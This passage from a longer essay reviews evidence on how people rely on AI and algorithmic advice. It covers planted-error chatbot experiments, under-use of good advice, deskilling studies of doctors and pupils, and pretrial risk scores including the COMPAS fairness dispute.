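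Sales suggests letting a machine decide, with review by a human court on request. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 claimants ask for a human hearing. Giving each of them three hours would take 300 hours, compared with about 83 hours for five-minute checks of all 1,000 decisions. Everyone who asked would get a judge who had read the file, and nobody else would be told that a person had decided their case. But a claimant who loses her benefits because of the machine's mistake is protected only if she knows she can ask for a hearing, and people who have just lost their income may not have the time or confidence to ask.

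## Whether people can tell good advice from bad

The dispute between the first two positions depends largely on whether a judge can recognise a risk score's wrong labels well enough that most of her overrides are right. Researchers have tested this ability in other settings by giving people both correct and deliberately incorrect advice and counting how often they accept each.

### A chatbot that was right half the time

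*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people. All three were preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

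Some participants had a chatbot beside each question, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and could ask it whatever they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time. These are the results of the first experiment, which had 359 participants:

| Condition | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
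| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, its answer right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, its answer wrong | 31.5% |

Participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Across all the questions for which the chatbot's answer was wrong, including those on which participants didn't consult it, they ended up with its answer about 42% of the time.

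Many of the people who followed a wrong answer would also have been wrong alone. Shaw and Nave did not ask for an answer before the advice, so the number can only be estimated roughly. Without a chatbot, about 54 of every 100 answers were wrong. Out of every 100 people who saw a wrong answer from the chatbot, 80 followed it. If the people who asked the chatbot were no better or worse than the rest, about 54 of those 80 would have been wrong anyway, and the chatbot misled the other 26, out of the 46 who would have been right. By the same reasoning, right advice corrected about 47 of the 54 who would have been wrong.

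These participants accepted about 87% of the right advice they needed and 57% of the wrong advice that could hurt them. A judge who did the same in the 100 made-up cases would score about 82, against 80 for the tool alone. So people seem somewhat able to tell good advice from bad, and on these figures that ability is just enough to make overriding the tool worthwhile.

People with the chatbot were 77% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65% for those without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In the third experiment, participants rated each answer separately and were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right, so they could not rely on their confidence to tell which answers needed checking.

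Time pressure seemed to remove what ability people had to tell the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. In the second experiment, participants with 30 seconds per question followed 67% of the right answers and 72% of the wrong ones. Without a time limit, the figures were 80% and 75%, though the change in the gap between right and wrong answers was too small to rule out chance. A judge with a few minutes for each defendant may be closer to the participants who had 30 seconds.

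In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each right answer, along with an entry in a $20 lottery, and told them after every question whether they had been right.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was wrong | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Answered correctly, no chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
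| Answered correctly, chatbot right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Answered correctly, chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Participants accepted more of the right advice and less of the wrong, so they got better at telling the two apart and didn't just become more cautious. But they also became much better at answering alone, and wrong advice from the chatbot still left them 19 points below that level. That baseline is imprecise because each person answered only one question without the chatbot. The same people got both the money and the feedback, so we can't tell from the experiment which one helped.

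People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers, and people who did better on a short reasoning test were less likely to. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) found something similar when 295 people judged whether faces were real or computer-generated. Each face came with guidance that was right only half the time, which is no better than guessing. Among participants who thought the guidance came from AI, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from fake ones. Among those who thought it came from people, trust in people made no difference.

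### Fewer people say they don't know

Participants in these experiments had to give an answer, but Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) let people decline in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. They chose details that people rarely write about online so that the chatbot, Step 3.5 Flash, would make up an answer, and it was wrong almost every time.

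Without the chatbot, and with no money at stake, people declined to answer 17% to 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment, compared with 1% to 6% when they had it. They answered more questions with the chatbot but got only 9.2% right, compared with 27.5% without it, so it must have led some people to give up correct answers that they knew or would have guessed. People's confidence rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale in the one experiment that measured it.

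It made little difference whether people had asked for the advice. In the last experiment, the chatbot's answer appeared beside the question automatically, and the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1%. Judges also receive risk scores whether or not they ask for them. A judge must eventually rule on bail, but she can sometimes wait until someone has checked the defendant's address. She may be less inclined to wait if a risk label has already made her feel sure.

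The researchers also tried paying people 10 cents for each right answer and taking away 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining. The third experiment to use payment-free and paid groups was the one with automatic advice. The one before it, which reminded people of the stakes at every question, had these results:

| | No chatbot | Chatbot available |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer, unpaid | 32% | 2% |
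| Declined to answer, paid | 41% | 8% |
| Answered correctly, unpaid | 28% | 11% |
| Answered correctly, paid | 27% | 16% |

Under these rules people should answer only when they think they are more likely right than wrong. Paid participants without the chatbot nearly broke even, losing about 3 cents each over the six questions, while those with it lost about 36 cents. Payment made participants consult the chatbot a little less, on 4.5 questions instead of 5.3. It reversed about 5 points of the 17-point drop in accuracy that the chatbot had caused, and only 6 points of the 30-point drop in "I don't know" answers. The sums were small, and Marcoccia and colleagues don't know whether larger ones would have had more effect.

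### Doctors given wrong advice

Few people have much practice at remembering turtles, but doctors have years of training in diagnosis, so they should be more likely to notice bad advice about it.

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial of how far doctors defer to ChatGPT, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports the results. The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group got suggestions without errors, and the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the other group's suggestions. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, and those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

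The course didn't fully protect the doctors from bad advice. It may have helped, but we can't tell because the trial didn't include untrained doctors. The trial also compared good advice with bad advice, so doctors given bad advice could have scored lower partly because they missed out on good suggestions, even if they rejected many of the bad ones.

The same caution applies to an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct so that the product would seem credible, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

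| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If the two sets of mammograms were equally hard, a radiologist who ignored the suggestions would have done about as well on both. The gaps of 60, 57 and 37 points therefore show how strongly the suggestions influenced each group, combining the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The most experienced radiologists resisted the wrong suggestions best, but still got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

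Inexperienced doctors may also have the most to gain from good advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that language models' lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Biased lists removed much of the benefit. This is a problem for the second position, because the people with the best reason to use a tool are often the least able to notice when it is wrong.

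### What rigged questions can and cannot show

Researchers plant errors because ordinary ones are too rare to study without a large number of cases. The 44 doctors diagnosed six cases each, for a total of 264 diagnoses. If ChatGPT had made a serious mistake in 6% of them, the researchers would have had only about 16 mistakes to study. Planting errors is a good way to find out what people do when they get a wrong answer.

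Whether people are better off with the tool depends on how often it is wrong. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people's accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by about 14 when it was wrong. If those effects held at other error rates, people would benefit from any chatbot that was right more than about 36% of the time. With one that was right 95% of the time, they would answer about 69% of the questions correctly, compared with 46% without it.

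But 69% is also far below the chatbot's own 95%. Most of the shortfall would come from people who didn't ask. Even people who always asked would do worse than the chatbot, because out of 100 questions they would reject about seven of its right answers and at most one of its wrong ones. This behaviour looks like over-reliance when the chatbot is wrong half the time, but if the chatbot were nearly always right, under-reliance would hurt people's accuracy more.

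People might not behave the same way. Someone who has seen a tool give 50 right answers in a row may check the next one less carefully than someone who has just caught it in a mistake. But planted errors can be unusually hard to catch. In the bat-and-ball question, a chatbot that says 10 cents gives the answer most people had already thought of, while one that said $40 would fool hardly anyone. Ordinary mistakes presumably include some that are hard to catch and some that are easy.

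Rigged questions also make it hard to judge whether people are being unreasonable. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, since the tool was unreliable. But the participants didn't know that, and nobody told them when it was wrong. Several of the newer chatbots the researchers tried often got the film questions right, apart from the hardest one. People who have found chatbots good at trivia may have been following a sensible strategy that happened to fail here. It is harder to defend being 76% sure about a detail in a film based on one short answer.

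### Advice that people leave unused

Long before chatbots, psychologists found that people usually make too little use of advice. In a typical experiment, a person estimates a number, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final one. The weight of advice is how far they move towards the adviser's estimate, from 0% for ignoring it to 100% for adopting it. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, they moved 32% of the way when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. If two people are equally accurate and make independent errors, each should move 50% of the way towards the other, and further towards someone more accurate.

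Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, measured how much this habit reduces accuracy. Their 89 participants watched a cloud of dots for half a second, in which some dots moved in the same direction and the rest appeared and disappeared at random. Participants judged that direction and said how confident they were, then saw an artificial adviser's judgement and confidence before giving a final answer. Each participant worked with seven advisers, for 54 rounds each. Some advisers differed from the participant in accuracy, some in confidence, and some in how well their confidence indicated whether they were right.

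The researchers compared participants with a statistical model that calculated the best final answer from what the participant could have known at that point. In the first experiment, participants learned about the advisers only by seeing the correct answer after every round. Advice raised their accuracy from 42% to 51% on average. They moved only 36% of the way towards the advice, although the advisers were about as accurate overall as the participants.

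Participants missed the most potential improvement when the advice was best. With an adviser about 20 points more accurate than themselves, they improved by 16 points but still finished 6 points below the adviser and 12 below the model. They recognized that the adviser was better, rating its accuracy about 10 points above their own, but gave its answers less than half of the weight. With an adviser 20 points less accurate than themselves, they lost almost nothing.

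Participants did distinguish somewhat between good and bad advice. They moved further towards an adviser when it was more confident than usual, and did so more when its confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. The model did this much more strongly. Participants were also too impressed by advisers that were always confident, even when those advisers were no more accurate than the others. This could be a particular problem with chatbots, which often sound confident.

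Before the second experiment, Zonca and colleagues told participants their own accuracy and each adviser's, but participants still made the same errors. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) compares this to telling oneself a little too often that an expert knows more on average, "but not in this particular case". Meehl had the same worry about his broken-leg example, that people would too often see exceptions to a generally reliable prediction.

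Doctors may leave good advice unused too. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. Some had access to a language model, and others had only the usual reference sources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

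Some of those doctors may have seen the right diagnosis and rejected it. Others may have asked the model a narrow question and never seen the answer it gave when the researchers presented the whole case. Only the first group under-relied in the sense of rejecting correct advice, but patients would be worse off in both cases.

In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people followed a chatbot's wrong answers 80% of the time, but in the dots experiment they moved only about a third of the way towards advisers who were, on average, as good at judging moving dots as they were. One likely reason is the timing of the advice. Participants in the dots experiment had already committed to an answer when the advice arrived, and they may have been reluctant to abandon it. Shaw and Nave's participants could ask the chatbot before they had worked anything out, and those who asked may have had no answer to defend.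 The chatbot also gave reasons for its answers, while the dots advisers gave only a direction and a confidence rating. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these differences matters most, but together they suggest that the same person could rely on a tool too much if she consults it before forming her own answer and too little if she consults it afterwards.

### People and AI against the better of the two

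*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This loss appeared in tasks where people had to make a decision, while the combination did better in tasks where they created something, such as a piece of text. The combination also tended to beat both people and AI alone when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

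This last pattern can arise even if people judge good AI as well as they judge bad AI. Suppose someone who disagrees with a tool accepts 50% of its right advice and 20% of its wrong advice. In the 100 made-up cases, where the tool scores 80 and the person 70, they score 60 + 10 + 8 = 78 together, which is 2 points worse than the tool alone. If the scores are swapped, so that the person is right in 20 of the 30 disagreements and the tool in 10, they score 60 + 5 + 16 = 81 together, which is 1 point better than the person alone. As Zonca and colleagues found with the dots, someone who favours their own opinion is harmed little by a bad adviser but misses much of the benefit of a good one.

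The average is now mainly of historical interest, because nearly all of these experiments predate the widespread use of chatbots. As AI improves, it will outperform people on more tasks. If people kept treating advice the same way, combinations of people and AI would then do worse than AI alone more often. But an average over many kinds of task also doesn't rule out that a particular group of people could learn to use a particular tool well.

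*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a later reanalysis of the same research (which it counts as 74 studies), found that most of the experiments left out features that help people learn, such as telling them afterwards whether they had been right. Combinations of people and AI did somewhat better when researchers gave this feedback. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when people also got feedback, and with losses when they didn't. A plausible reason is that people without feedback can't find out which explanations to believe.

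The reanalysis compares experiments that differed in many other ways, so it can't prove that feedback caused the gains. Its result fits Shaw and Nave's third experiment, where people who got both feedback and money became better at rejecting wrong answers. But feedback has limits. In the dots experiment, participants learned the right direction after every round and still gave good advisers too little weight.

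The evidence so far favours the first position when the tool is clearly better than its user and the user gets little feedback. The second position has the better case when the user is nearly as good as the tool, or knows things that it doesn't, and can find out which of her overrides were right. Neither result comes from watching people use a tool with ordinary faults in their ordinary work.

### What would settle the question

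The closest thing to such a test is a randomised trial in cardiology. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations, or made-up statements, in 6.5% of the responses from AMIE, a medical language model. The researchers had not planted these errors. The cardiologists usually noticed them when using the model, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall than without it. This supports the second position, although some of the made-up statements were mild, such as an assumption about a patient's sex, and may have been easy to spot. The true rate could be higher if the 6.5% includes only what cardiologists noticed.

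*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, which tested a voice-based assistant during live consultations, points out that most randomised evidence comes from fixed texts or structured tasks. In a real consultation, the patient can mention a new symptom halfway through, and the doctor has other patients waiting.

A better trial would take place in a clinic, bank or benefits office where people already use the tool and where someone eventually learns the right answer. The tool would make mistakes at its usual rate. In some cases, chosen at random, staff would record their own answer before seeing the tool's advice. In others they would see the advice from the start, since recording an answer first may change how people treat advice. In a further random sample they would decide without the tool, to show how well they do alone.

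The researchers would have to count both over-reliance and under-reliance. They could then check whether overrides were right more often than wrong, and compare the staff's results with those the tool would have had alone.

Such a trial would need to be large. If a tool is wrong 5% of the time, researchers need 4,000 cases to see 200 wrong recommendations, and in some of those staff would have made the same mistake without the tool. The trial would also need to last long enough for people to get used to the tool, because a doctor who checks every suggestion in the first week may have stopped by the sixth month.

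## Whether long reliance weakens the ability to check

Most of those experiments lasted minutes or hours, but a judge might use risk scores for twenty years. By then she may have become worse at recognising a wrong score, or she may have stopped looking for one.

### Leaving people the hard cases

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a factory can make its human operators both more important and less capable. Designers automate whatever they can, which leaves the operator mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But operators learn to control a process by controlling it, and they get worse without practice. A skilled operator moves the process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After years of only watching, an operator may be a novice again, and the failures he has to handle take more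 skill than usual.

An operator who takes over after an alarm also knows less about what is happening at that moment. According to Bainbridge, manual operators might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to an alarm has no time to do this.

The judge faces a similar problem if a risk score works well for long-term residents and badly for newcomers. She needs her own judgement mainly for the newcomers, but she gets little practice using it if she follows the labels for everyone else.

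Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of operators, who, unlike the people watching the first automated plants, would never have run one by hand. Lord Sales's warning that lawyers might lack the training to check AI is closer to this worry about never acquiring a skill than to the worry about losing one. Bainbridge thought classroom teaching was a poor substitute for experience, because this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Plants that rarely need a person to step in may have to spend the most on training.

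Pilots in automated cockpits seem to lose flying skills they rarely practise, especially mental ones such as navigating and remembering procedures, according to work by Casner and colleagues cited in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026). A judge's skills are more like these mental skills than like steering.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Even an operator who keeps his skills may not be paying attention when he needs them. Bainbridge wrote that people do not monitor a machine effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time, a tendency researchers call complacency. She cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Some plants made operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

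Doctors may also look less carefully when they have help. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while examining the bowel with AI, and another in which doctors missed more on mammograms when they expected AI support. These results fit Bainbridge's claim, though they concern whether doctors have help more than how reliable that help is.

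If people do check less as a tool improves, each remaining error is more likely to get through. Suppose a tool is wrong in 100 cases out of 1,000 and its user catches 60 of the errors, so 40 get through. A new version is wrong in only 50 cases, but the user has relaxed and catches only 10, so 40 still get through. But if a later version is wrong in only 20 cases, at most 20 errors can get through, even if nobody checks. Less checking can therefore cancel out a modest improvement in a tool, but not a very large one, unless the remaining errors are more serious.

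People sometimes rely on a tool less the longer they have it. In Virginia, risk scores influenced judges less over time.

### Doctors working without AI again

Budzyń and colleagues' study is the best-known evidence that experts lose skill by using AI. In late 2021, four Polish clinics installed software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, then switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in the three months or so before the software arrived and the three months after.

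| Period | Examinations | Doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The 6-point fall in adenoma detection in examinations without AI is probably not due to chance. It can't be because the doctors never learned the skill, since each of the 19 had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study had no comparison group of clinics that never got the software, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.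 They had no data on how long each doctor spent looking, so they could not adjust for it, and busier doctors may have hurried.

The last row of the table is also odd. Doctors found adenomas less often with AI than they had without it a few months earlier, although this difference could be due to chance. Lost skill could explain the drop only if the loss outweighed the software's help. A change in the patients or the workload would more simply explain why rates were lower both with and without AI.

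Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused without AI. This seems more likely than that they forgot how to recognize adenomas, since the researchers argue that such experienced doctors' skills would not normally change much in so short a time. A loss of attention might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but it would be no better for patients whose adenomas were missed.

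A longer study, however, found that doctors did not get worse at working without AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes how Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years, using more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Those who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients at the start improved, while the others stayed about the same. The research team included developers of the software, and good doctors might have improved over three years anyway. Still, the study is evidence that regular use of AI does not inevitably make experts worse.

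### Learning with a chatbot

Pupils are a better group than experts for studying whether people acquire a skill at all. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and the pupils practised problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Some classes practised with only their notes and textbook. Others also had either a chatbot much like ChatGPT or a tutoring version that had the correct solutions and gave hints instead of answers.

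| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28% | 32% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Tutoring chatbot | 65% | 32% |

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did much better in practice, but scored 17% lower on the exam (about 5 points out of 100) than pupils without AI. They were still learning the material, so they had mostly failed to acquire the skill rather than lost it. Their most common message to the chatbot was "What is the answer?", and Bastani and colleagues think the way pupils used it did more harm than its mistakes, even though it gave correct answers only about half the time.

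The pupils with the ordinary chatbot didn't realise they had learned less, and those with the tutoring version thought they had done better in the exam when they hadn't. Someone who doesn't realise how little they have learned has no reason to check a chatbot's answers more carefully.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports similar effects in adults after about 15 minutes. In three randomised experiments, some people worked through practice problems with GPT-5, which had the right answers, and others worked without it. The researchers then took the AI away without warning and gave everyone the same three problems.

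| Task | Correct after using AI | Correct without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is partly due to who took the test. The researchers left out people who got fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems right, but people with AI could pass by copying its answers. The exclusions therefore removed 26% of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it, so more of the people who were bad at fractions remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers used a short test to select people before anyone had AI, and the gap shrank to 6 points.

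The people without AI had practised more and saw the correct solution whenever they got a problem wrong, which may help explain that remaining gap. Lost skill is an unlikely cause, since adults don't forget fractions in a quarter of an hour. Effort may also matter, because people who had used AI skipped more of the final problems in the first and third experiments, and nobody lost money by giving up. Liu and colleagues don't know whether the effects would last until the next day or build up over years of use.

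How people used the AI seemed to matter, but people who chose different ways of using it probably differed in other ways as well. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked it for answers got 65% of the final problems right, while those who asked for hints got 76%, about the same as people who never had it. Those who had the AI but ignored it got 89%, which was 12 points higher than people who never had it, even though neither group used it.

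In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people who had asked for AI help later gave 3.42 correct answers a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. The help may not have caused this difference, because slower people may have been more likely to ask for it.

Other experiments have found no harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had used AI for a task did no worse on follow-up questions without it, and less educated participants did modestly better. But the questions were about the same task, so participants may have remembered what the AI told them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares a range of studies and finds effects on unaided ability that run from clearly negative to clearly positive. The effect may depend on whether the person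 or the AI does the thinking, but this is not yet established.

### Whether the skill is worth keeping

An accountant who has become slow at adding long columns by hand has lost little that her clients need. Defenders of the first position can say the same of a judge who has become worse at predicting missed court dates, if a risk score predicts them better and remains available.

Doctors who work without AI to keep their skills can miss adenomas they would have found with it. At the Polish clinics' later rates, they would find adenomas in about three fewer patients per 100 colonoscopies than they would with AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points, which would make the difference about eight patients. Doctors could avoid these misses by practising on a simulator, and judges could similarly practise on old case files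 with the labels hidden.

AI can also help people learn. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people, in which those who received ChatGPT's written help with mathematics improved by 17%, compared with about 2% for those who got no help. The tutoring chatbot in Turkey at least did not harm learning. To help new judges learn from a risk score, a court could show them which facts raised it and later tell them what the defendant did.

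The argument for letting a skill lapse is strongest when the tool is always available and someone else can tell if it stops working. It is weaker for a judge whose court relies on her to catch the tool's mistakes.

### Doing a task and checking it

The pupils solved problems themselves, and the Polish doctors looked for adenomas with the software switched off, so none of these tests measured how well people find an AI's mistakes.

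Losing the skill of doing a task matters most when the tool leaves something out. Checking an answer the tool has given can take less skill than doing the task. A pupil who has forgotten how to solve an equation can still put the chatbot's answer back into it and see whether the two sides match. But finding an omission sometimes means doing the whole task again. A doctor can look closely at a harmless fold that the software has marked as a polyp, but she will find a polyp it missed only by searching for herself. A judge can check a missed hearing with a phone call, but to notice that the score has left something out she has to read the file and form her own view.

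Checking also requires knowledge of the tool, which people can gain by using it. After ten years of using a risk score, a judge may be worse at predicting on her own who will miss court, but better at recognising the kinds of defendant the score gets wrong. She can learn about the score's errors only from the defendants she releases, because those she detains have no chance to miss court.

Trattner describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues that comes closer to measuring the ability to check. People were better at judging whether claims were true while using AI, but over the weeks they became less accurate on new claims just after using it. The study had no group without AI, so boredom could also explain the decline. Judging a claim is also not quite the same as judging an AI's answer about it.

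The 100 made-up cases show how a loss of skill could go unnoticed. The judge who accepted 90% of the tool's right advice and 50% of its wrong advice scored 83, against the tool's 80. Suppose that after years of following labels, she now makes the same mistake as the tool in five of the ten cases where only she used to be right. If she treats advice as before in the remaining disagreements, she scores 60 + 18 + 2.5 = 80.5. Her score has barely changed, but she now adds almost nothing to the tool, and without it she would score 65 instead of 70.

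### Tests over several years

Trattner proposes testing people on new claims, without AI, some time after they have used it. He would compare them with people who practised without AI and with people who spent the time on something unrelated. AI users might do worse than those who practised without it but still better than they did at the start, so researchers who want to measure lost skill also need to test people before anyone uses the tool.

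Researchers could randomly choose which clinics get the software now and which get it in three years. Every six months, doctors at all the clinics would look for adenomas in new recordings without AI. They would then review a second set with the software's markings, some of them wrong or missing, to test whether they could still catch its mistakes. Including both trainees and experienced doctors would help separate skills that people lose from skills they never acquire. If the experienced doctors got worse only in the clinics with the software, and stayed worse after a few weeks without it, lost skill would be a much better explanation than inattention or a change in patients.

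A study of whether long reliance on software weakens doctors' ability to check it has to begin before clinics adopt the software. Once every clinic uses it, there is no comparison group, and nobody can measure how well the doctors worked without it.

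## What risk scores have done to judges' decisions

American courts have used risk scores for long enough that researchers can study how they affect judges' decisions. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on whether the scores predict what defendants will do, whether they predict it better than judges, and whether judges who see them make better decisions. A yes to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a yes to the next. For example, a score could predict better than every judge but have no effect on their decisions if they never looked at it.

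### How a score is built

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions use, works much like Burgess's points for parole. It combines nine facts about a defendant, according to Imai, Jiang and colleagues' *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). One is age, and the rest come from the criminal record, such as earlier convictions and missed court dates. Race and gender are not included. The designers used past cases to weight each fact, and apparently rounded the weights to whole numbers to make the adding easy. The defendant gets two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. New Mexico adopted the PSA in 2017, and its courts received the UNM Institute for Social Research's *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*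 (2025) last December.

The judge also sees a recommendation, such as release without bail. Each jurisdiction writes its own rules for turning scores into recommendations, based on its resources and how much risk it will tolerate. A judge who overrides the recommendation may therefore accept the prediction and disagree only about how much risk to tolerate.

### How well the scores predict

Researchers usually report a tool's accuracy as an AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the chance that the tool gave a randomly chosen defendant who reoffended a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who didn't, counting a tie as half. Guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an earlier review of six pretrial tools that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73, so the tools put roughly 27% to 36% of such pairs in the wrong order. For the PSA alone, Advancing Pretrial Policy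 and Research's *PSA Research Summary* (2021) gives a range of 0.55 to 0.68, depending on the place and the outcome. It calls 0.55 "fair", though that is only slightly better than guessing.

Here is what an AUC of about 0.69 could look like for 100 made-up defendants:

| Score | Defendants | New arrest | No new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 6 | 34 |
| Medium | 40 | 13 | 27 |
| High | 20 | 11 | 9 |

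The score sorts people into groups much better than it predicts what individuals will do. The high group is more than three times as likely as the low group to face a new arrest, but 9 of the 20 "high risk" defendants would not have been arrested again. A court that predicted a new arrest for everyone in the high group and nobody else would be right 72 times, compared with 70 if it predicted no arrests at all.

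Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more confidence in studies of missed court dates, which the court itself records, because many crimes go unreported and arrests depend partly on where police patrol. However, court records don't show whether a defendant fled the state or missed the date because a bus broke down.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial risk tool that some courts use for bail and sentencing. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had given high scores to Black defendants more often than to white ones. The company replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race, which can be true even if ProPublica's finding is also correct.

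Suppose 50 of 100 people in group A will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in group B. In both groups, a tool labels 60% of the future reoffenders "high risk", and 60% of its "high risk" labels are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| "High risk" labels | 50 | 20 |
| Labels that prove right | 30 | 12 |
| Labels that prove wrong | 20 | 8 |
| Wrong labels as a share of those who won't reoffend | 40% (20 of 50) | 10% (8 of 80) |

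People labeled high risk are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, as the company said of COMPAS. But among people who would not have reoffended, those in group A are four times as likely as those in group B to be labeled high risk, which is the kind of disparity journalists objected to in COMPAS.

No adjustment can remove the conflict. Let *b* be the share of a group that reoffends (the base rate), *t* the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels "high risk", and *v* the share of those labels that prove right. Out of 100 people, the tool rightly labels 100*bt*. Those are a share *v* of all its labels, so it wrongly labels 100*bt*(1 − *v*)/*v*. Dividing by the 100(1 − *b*) people who won't reoffend gives the false-alarm rate:

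*b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*

If *v* and *t* are the same in both groups but *b* differs, the false-alarm rates must also differ, unless the tool never wrongly labels anyone. A court could equalise the rates by using a different cutoff for each group, but "high risk" would then mean something different in each group.

The judge needs the label to mean the same thing for everyone because she has to decide what to do about each defendant. A defendant who would not have reoffended has more reason to care about the false-alarm rate. Statistics can't determine whose concern should take priority, but a more accurate tool would make the choice matter less. If 90% of the labels were right instead of 60%, the false-alarm rates would be about 7% and 2%. If group A's base rate is high partly because police patrol its streets more, the label doesn't mean the same thing in both groups.

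### An algorithm against judges

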